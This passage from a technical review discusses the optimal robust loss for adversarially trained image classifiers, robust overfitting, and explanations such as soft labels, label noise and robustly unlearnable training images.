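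The results for network size are less clear. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 both had a lower loss than the smaller ResNet-18, but ResNet-101 had a higher loss than ResNet-50. ResNet-101 has the same layout as ResNet-50 with 17 extra blocks of layers, and each block adds its output to its input. If the extra blocks output zero, the two networks compute the same function. So if the figures are accurate, training must have failed to find a better function that ResNet-101 could represent.

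However, the figures cannot all be accurate, because ResNet-50's loss of 0.387 is below 0.401, the supposed minimum for any classifier. The main text of the published paper also gives 0.401 as the optimum and 0.42 as ResNet-101's loss, but it does not mention ResNet-50. ResNet-18's loss in the appendix matches the one that the main text compares with the optimum, which suggests that all these figures refer to the same images. If they do, AutoAttack missed the worst inputs often enough to understate ResNet-50's average loss by at least 0.014.

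One possible reason is that AutoAttack searches for inputs the network misclassifies, which need not be the inputs with the highest cross-entropy. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, explain that one of AutoAttack's main components guides its search with two losses, cross-entropy and a loss based on differences between the network's raw class scores. Suppose the adversary could push the true class's probability down to 0.1, but the attack finds an input where it is 0.4. The network's answer is wrong either way, so the error rate is correct, but the measured cross-entropy is 0.92 instead of 2.30.

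A weak attack can only make the gap for ResNet-18 look smaller than it is, so the finding that there is a gap still holds. The comparison between network sizes is unreliable, because the reported losses differ by only 0.03 to 0.06 and the attack may have understated some of them more than others.

### Three classes and more

In 2023, Dai and colleagues found a much larger gap with three classes. They trained a large network, WideResNet-28-10, with TRADES on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. At a budget where the optimal error rate was close to 0, the network's error rate under attack stayed near 0.6, compared with 0.667 for random guessing.

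Dai and colleagues write that either the limits of the network or problems with optimisation could explain the gap. They tried three sizes of WideResNet, but the larger ones helped only at a budget of 1, the smallest they tested. They also tried removing the images that even the optimal classifier cannot get fully right, in case these made training harder. At a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, this raised the loss over the full training set from 0.57 to 0.64. Ordinary adversarial training generally did worse than TRADES on three-class MNIST, the reverse of the two-class result from 2021. It also could not fit the CIFAR-10 data.

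With all ten classes, computing the exact optimum takes too long, so Dai and colleagues calculated lower and upper bounds on it. The trained networks' error rates were well above even the upper bound. Networks with certified robustness, meaning a mathematical proof that no allowed change alters the answer, also fell short. The best certified error rates on CIFAR-10 were 0.6 at a budget of 1 and 0.8 at a budget of 2, where Dai and colleagues put the optimum at 0.

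### Robust training since then

Training methods have improved since the 2021 and 2023 experiments. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by accuracy under attack on all ten CIFAR-10 classes when the adversary may change each colour value by up to 8/255. In April 2026 the leader was a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. Its accuracy was 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. The best entry from before the July 2021 conference reached 66.56% under attack. The original TRADES network scores 53.08%, and the network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%.

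More training data accounts for some of the progress. A network about the size of the 2021 ResNet-18, trained with 100 million synthetic images, reaches 58.50%, well above the figure for the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues. As of early 2026, the leaderboard has no entries more recent than 2024.

*Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (2025) compares adversarial training with methods that aim to make a network resist most random changes instead of the worst one. Adversarial training was more versatile, improving both kinds of robustness across a wide range of settings.

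The leaderboard's scores cannot be compared directly with the 2021 losses, because the classes, the limits on the adversary and the measure all differ. But the 2023 bounds do apply to the leaderboard's adversary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by at most 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74. Dai and colleagues put the optimal error rate on the training images at 0 even when the adversary can move each image a distance of 2. Some classifier could therefore withstand the leaderboard's adversary on essentially every training image, while the best network fails on 26% of the test images.

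## What a bound on training data says about robust overfitting

The optimal loss is for the 10,000 sampled images, and the classifier that attains it may have memorised them. Bhagoji and colleagues warn that this classifier may do badly on new images, because the optimum for a sample differs from the optimum for the unknown distribution the images came from.

On average, the sample optimum is lower than the population optimum. The classifier that is best for the population has, averaged over random samples, a loss equal to the population optimum, and on any particular sample, the classifier that is best for that sample does at least as well. In the experiments, the sample optimum rose as the sample grew from 200 to 5,000 images per class. The share of conflicting pairs stayed about the same, but each image had more images in the other class to conflict with. Nobody knows how much further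 the optimum would rise with more images, because there is no known formula for the distribution the images come from.

### Two Gaussian classes

Bhagoji and colleagues could compute both optima for one kind of artificial data. Each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The class means are μ and −μ, and both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. The best attack moves every point of a class by the same vector: it shifts each class by z towards the other, so the means become μ − z and −(μ − z). The adversary chooses the allowed z that minimises

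d² = (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z)

Here d is half the distance between the shifted means, measured in units of spread. For equally frequent classes, the lowest possible loss is

E ln(1 + e^(−S)), where S is normal with mean 2d² and variance 4d²

S is the logarithm of the odds that the best classifier gives the true class after the attack. (The main text of the paper has some signs wrong in this result, but the derivation in the appendix is correct.)

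The proof bounds the optimum from both sides. If the adversary commits to the shift z, the classifier has to distinguish two overlapping Gaussians, and the lowest loss for that standard problem is the expression above. No classifier can therefore do better against an adversary that is free to change each point differently. The best classifier for the standard problem is linear, and the change that hurts a linear classifier most is the same for every point of a class. Here that change is z, so the adversary gains nothing from the extra freedom.

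Suppose the spread is 1 in every direction, each mean is 2 from the midpoint, and the budget is a Euclidean distance. Then d = 2 − ε:

| Budget ε | d | Lowest population loss | Lowest population error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.060 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.356 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |

These figures don't depend on the number of dimensions, but the sample optimum does. In 100 dimensions, two random points from opposite classes are typically about 15 apart, because small differences in 100 coordinates add up. At a budget of 2, only points within 4 of each other conflict, and a sample of 5,000 points per class would almost certainly contain no such pair. The sample optimum would then be 0, even though no classifier can beat guessing on new points at that budget. In two dimensions, the typical distance is about 4.5, so many pairs conflict.

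Bhagoji and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with randomly chosen spreads. The sample optimum was below the population optimum, slightly in 2 dimensions and by much more in 100. They advise caution with sample bounds, especially when the sample is small. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a related result showing that guarantees about robustness on new data must depend on the dimension unless the data have extra structure. Photographs are far from Gaussian, so we cannot infer from the simulations how large the difference is for CIFAR-10.

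### Robust overfitting

A network can therefore match the sample optimum and still fail on new images. This is less of a worry in ordinary training, where networks that fit their training data perfectly often do well on test data too. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that after a certain point, further training keeps lowering the robust loss on the training data but raises it on the test data. They called this robust overfitting.

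They ran adversarial training until it converged, measuring the error rate under attack on test images throughout. They then compared the lowest error rate with the average over the last five epochs, or passes through the training data. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they continued training networks that others had released.

| Dataset | Limit on the adversary | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
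|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 per colour value | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the version of a smaller network that did best on them. Its test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best version at any point in training. Other remedies did worse by the end of training. Penalties on large weights gave errors of 53.0% and 55.2%, cutout (which masks part of each image) gave 48.8%, and mixup (which blends pairs of images) gave 49.1%. Only extra data clearly beat early stopping. With 500,000 additional images labelled by another classifier, the best version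 reached 40.2%.

Early stopping also accounted for most of the apparent advantage of TRADES. The published TRADES error rate of 43.4% came from a network saved early in training, and ordinary adversarial training reached 43.2% when Rice and colleagues stopped it early too. Larger networks had lower error rates but still overfitted.

### Fitting and generalising in the 2021 experiments

The 2021 paper does not discuss robust overfitting. It cites Rice and colleagues only for early stopping, in a list of improvements to adversarial training, and the published version leaves open whether bringing the training loss closer to the optimum would help on new data. Any connection between the two papers is therefore an inference from the reported losses. These losses do separate two kinds of failure, because the optimum shows how low the training loss could have gone:

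| Dataset and budget | Optimum on training data | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0 | 0 | about 1 |
| MNIST, 3.0 | about 0 | 0.106 | 0.236 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4.6 | 0.305 | 0.349 | 0.348 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5.0 | 0.401 | 0.451 | 0.451 |

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1.0, both adversarial training and TRADES reached the optimum on the training images, but their accuracy under attack on the test images was just above 50%. The appendix does not name the classes. If they were cats and horses, as elsewhere in the paper, the networks were barely better than chance, and their test loss was worse than the 0.693 of a classifier that always outputs ½. A budget of 1.0, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by less than 2% of its range. That would rarely make a cat look like a horse, so the population optimum is probably low too, and the networks failed to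 generalise.

Bhagoji and colleagues conclude from this experiment that current robust classifiers are very far from the optimum of 0. But they compare a test result with a bound on training data, and the networks had attained that bound on the training data.

The result also does not prove robust overfitting in the strict sense. The appendix gives losses for trained networks but not how the test loss changed during training, so we cannot tell whether an earlier version of a network would have done better.

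On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 5.0, by contrast, the training and test losses were equal and both were above the optimum, so the network performed about as well on new images as on training images but fitted neither well enough. Early stopping would not help there. On MNIST at a budget of 3.0, the network overfitted and also failed to fit the training images well enough.

On MNIST, replacing ReLU with Leaky ReLU lowered the training loss slightly but raised the test loss from 0.236 to 0.348. Moving closer to the optimum on training data therefore does not always help on new data, though one pair of networks is not enough to settle the question that the paper leaves open.

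### Training on the optimal probabilities

Bhagoji and colleagues also tried using the optimal probabilities q as training labels. These "soft" labels give the true class a probability of q and the other class 1 − q, whereas ordinary "hard" labels give the true class a probability of 1.

Soft labels could make fitting easier. Suppose a 3 and a 7 conflict and their optimal probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. With hard labels, training on the 3 pushes the network's output on a shared image towards "3", training on the 7 pushes it towards "7", and the output has to settle at the right compromise. With soft labels, both examples have the same target, which gives "3" a probability of 2/3.

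The label of this 7 now favours the wrong class. Bhagoji and colleagues regard such labels as noise, so they clipped them by setting a minimum for the probability of the true class. They do not report its value. Clipping also keeps labels informative where the optimum is close to ½, since a label of exactly ½ carries no information about the class.

On Fashion-MNIST, the robust cross-entropy fell at both budgets:

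| Budget | Data | Hard labels | Clipped soft labels | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | Training | 0.349 | 0.326 | 0.305 |
| 4.6 | Test | 0.348 | 0.331 | unknown |
| 5.0 | Training | 0.451 | 0.419 | 0.401 |
| 5.0 | Test | 0.451 | 0.420 | unknown |

Soft labels closed about half of the gap on training data at a budget of 4.6 and nearly two thirds at 5.0, and most of the improvement carried over to the test images. This supports the view that poor training caused much of the gap, because the network had not changed. The loss fell by only 0.02 to 0.03, though, and the attack used to measure it understated one network's loss by at least 0.014. Soft labels also lowered the error rate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST over a range of budgets.

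The method doesn't change the labels at smaller budgets, because where the optimal loss is 0, every q is 1 and the optimal labels are the ordinary hard ones. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Rice and colleagues used budgets in this range. Their Euclidean budget was about 0.5, while conflicts between cats and horses begin at about 4. Other researchers have found that soft labels greatly reduce robust overfitting at such budgets, so those labels must contain information that the conflict graph lacks.

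### Label noise and smoothing

Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed an early remedy in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, which combines two kinds of smoothing. In knowledge distillation, a network learns from the output probabilities of another network, its teacher, as well as from the labels. In weight averaging, the final network uses weights averaged over many points in training. Across several datasets and attacks, the combination raised accuracy under attack by 0.22 to 2.03 percentage points and accuracy on unaltered images by 3.72 to 6.68.

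Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, proposed an explanation for why soft labels work. Adversarial training alters an image but keeps its label. If the alteration makes a cat look slightly like a dog, the correct label might be "cat" with probability 0.9, so a label of 1 is too high. Over many such images, keeping the original labels is equivalent to mislabelling a tenth of them, and a network that trains for long enough memorises the errors.

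They also proved a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

(ε/2)(1 − Q)(σ_m / L) − (ε²/4) σ_M

Q is the average probability that the original labels are correct, L limits how steeply the true class probabilities change from one image to the next, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of those probabilities. When the budget ε is small, the bound grows with ε, and it is larger for more ambiguous data. If every original image is unambiguous, Q is 1 and the bound is not positive, so the theorem guarantees noise only in data that were already somewhat ambiguous.

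The experiments are more persuasive. Dong and colleagues altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an attack on an adversarially trained network, and then trained a network on the fixed images in the ordinary way. The network overfitted when the alterations were large, but not when it was trained on the original images or on images with much larger random noise, which does not push an image towards another class. Overfitting also weakened when Dong and colleagues chose training images that other networks classified confidently.

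Their remedy uses an adversarially trained network as the teacher and adjusts the confidence of its labels using held-out images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack had dropped by 5.93 points between the best version of the network and the last. The new labels reduced that drop to 0.25 points and raised the best version's accuracy under attack from 47.35% to 49.05%.

With these labels, Dong and colleagues try to estimate how ambiguous an altered image is in the population. OptProb, from the 2021 paper, gives an image an uncertain label only if the sample contains a conflicting image, and at small budgets it contains none. The difference between the two kinds of label is much like that between the population optimum and the sample optimum.

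*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports that deliberately adding label noise was very effective at preventing robust overfitting. This complicates the label-noise account, because if wrong labels were harmful in themselves, adding more should have made overfitting worse. The finding is compatible with that account if the added noise changes from one epoch to the next, because the random errors then average out to a soft label and the network has no fixed error to memorise.

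### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, focus on what the network learns rather than on the labels. They distinguish features that belong to one class from features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help the network tell a truck from a frog, but they also raise its score for "car", which increases the loss under a hard label. Wei and colleagues argue that, late in training, the training loss falls further because the network stops using shared features, and that this makes it less robust on new images.

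Their measure of shared features on CIFAR-10 rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 when the network was most robust, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. It hardly fell when the network was trained on a teacher's soft labels. The evidence is mostly a correlation, supported by proofs for a simple linear model with three classes. The explanation also applies only when there are at least three classes, because a feature that cats and horses share cannot help to tell them apart. If the CIFAR-10 networks of 2021 classified only cats and horses, something else made them fail on the test images.

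Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace robust overfitting to particular training images. For each network design, they trained 60 networks, using six methods with ten random starts each, and took each network at its most robust point in training. All 60 ResNet-18 networks got the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images wrong under attack. For WRN-34-10, a much larger design, the number was 1,559. Lee and Chung call such images robustly unlearnable for a given design. When they replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones, ordinary adversarial training overfitted more as the share of unlearnable images rose.

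They proved that this can happen in a two-layer network that cannot represent the feature identifying some of its training images. The network soon learns the images it can represent, which then stop influencing the weights. Hard labels on the other images keep changing the weights, and the network can fit those labels only by memorising random details. An attacker can exploit those details even on images of the learnable kind, and the error rate under attack rises to about one half. If the labels on the unlearnable images are uncertain, training no longer drives the network to memorise these details.

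In this account, a good teacher is uncertain about the images its student cannot learn. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods. With the teacher that was confident on these images, the student's accuracy under attack fell by an average of 7.23 points from its peak, compared with 0.53 points with the uncertain teacher. Among a wider range of teachers, the more robust ones tended to produce less robust students.

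Given this result, a robust training loss close to 0 may be a sign of memorising in a network the size of ResNet-18. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets there are essentially no conflicts, so the optimal probability is 1 for every image, including the 5,217 that ResNet-18 could not learn. Labels taken from the optimal classifier would therefore assign high confidence to exactly the images where, according to Lee and Chung, high confidence is harmful.

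Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that large enough networks can have almost no robust training error and still do well on new data, if the classes are well separated and the perturbation budget is suitable. They did not show that training finds such networks, and they also found that some gap between training and test performance is inevitable. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports, in its survey of remedies, that extra training data can eliminate robust overfitting but requires a lot of computation.

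*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the way adversarial training is formulated. It proposes a version in which the attacker directly targets classification errors while the network still minimises a surrogate loss, and robust overfitting disappeared in the tests. If this result holds more widely, networks should not be trained on the problem whose exact solution is the lowest robust cross-entropy.
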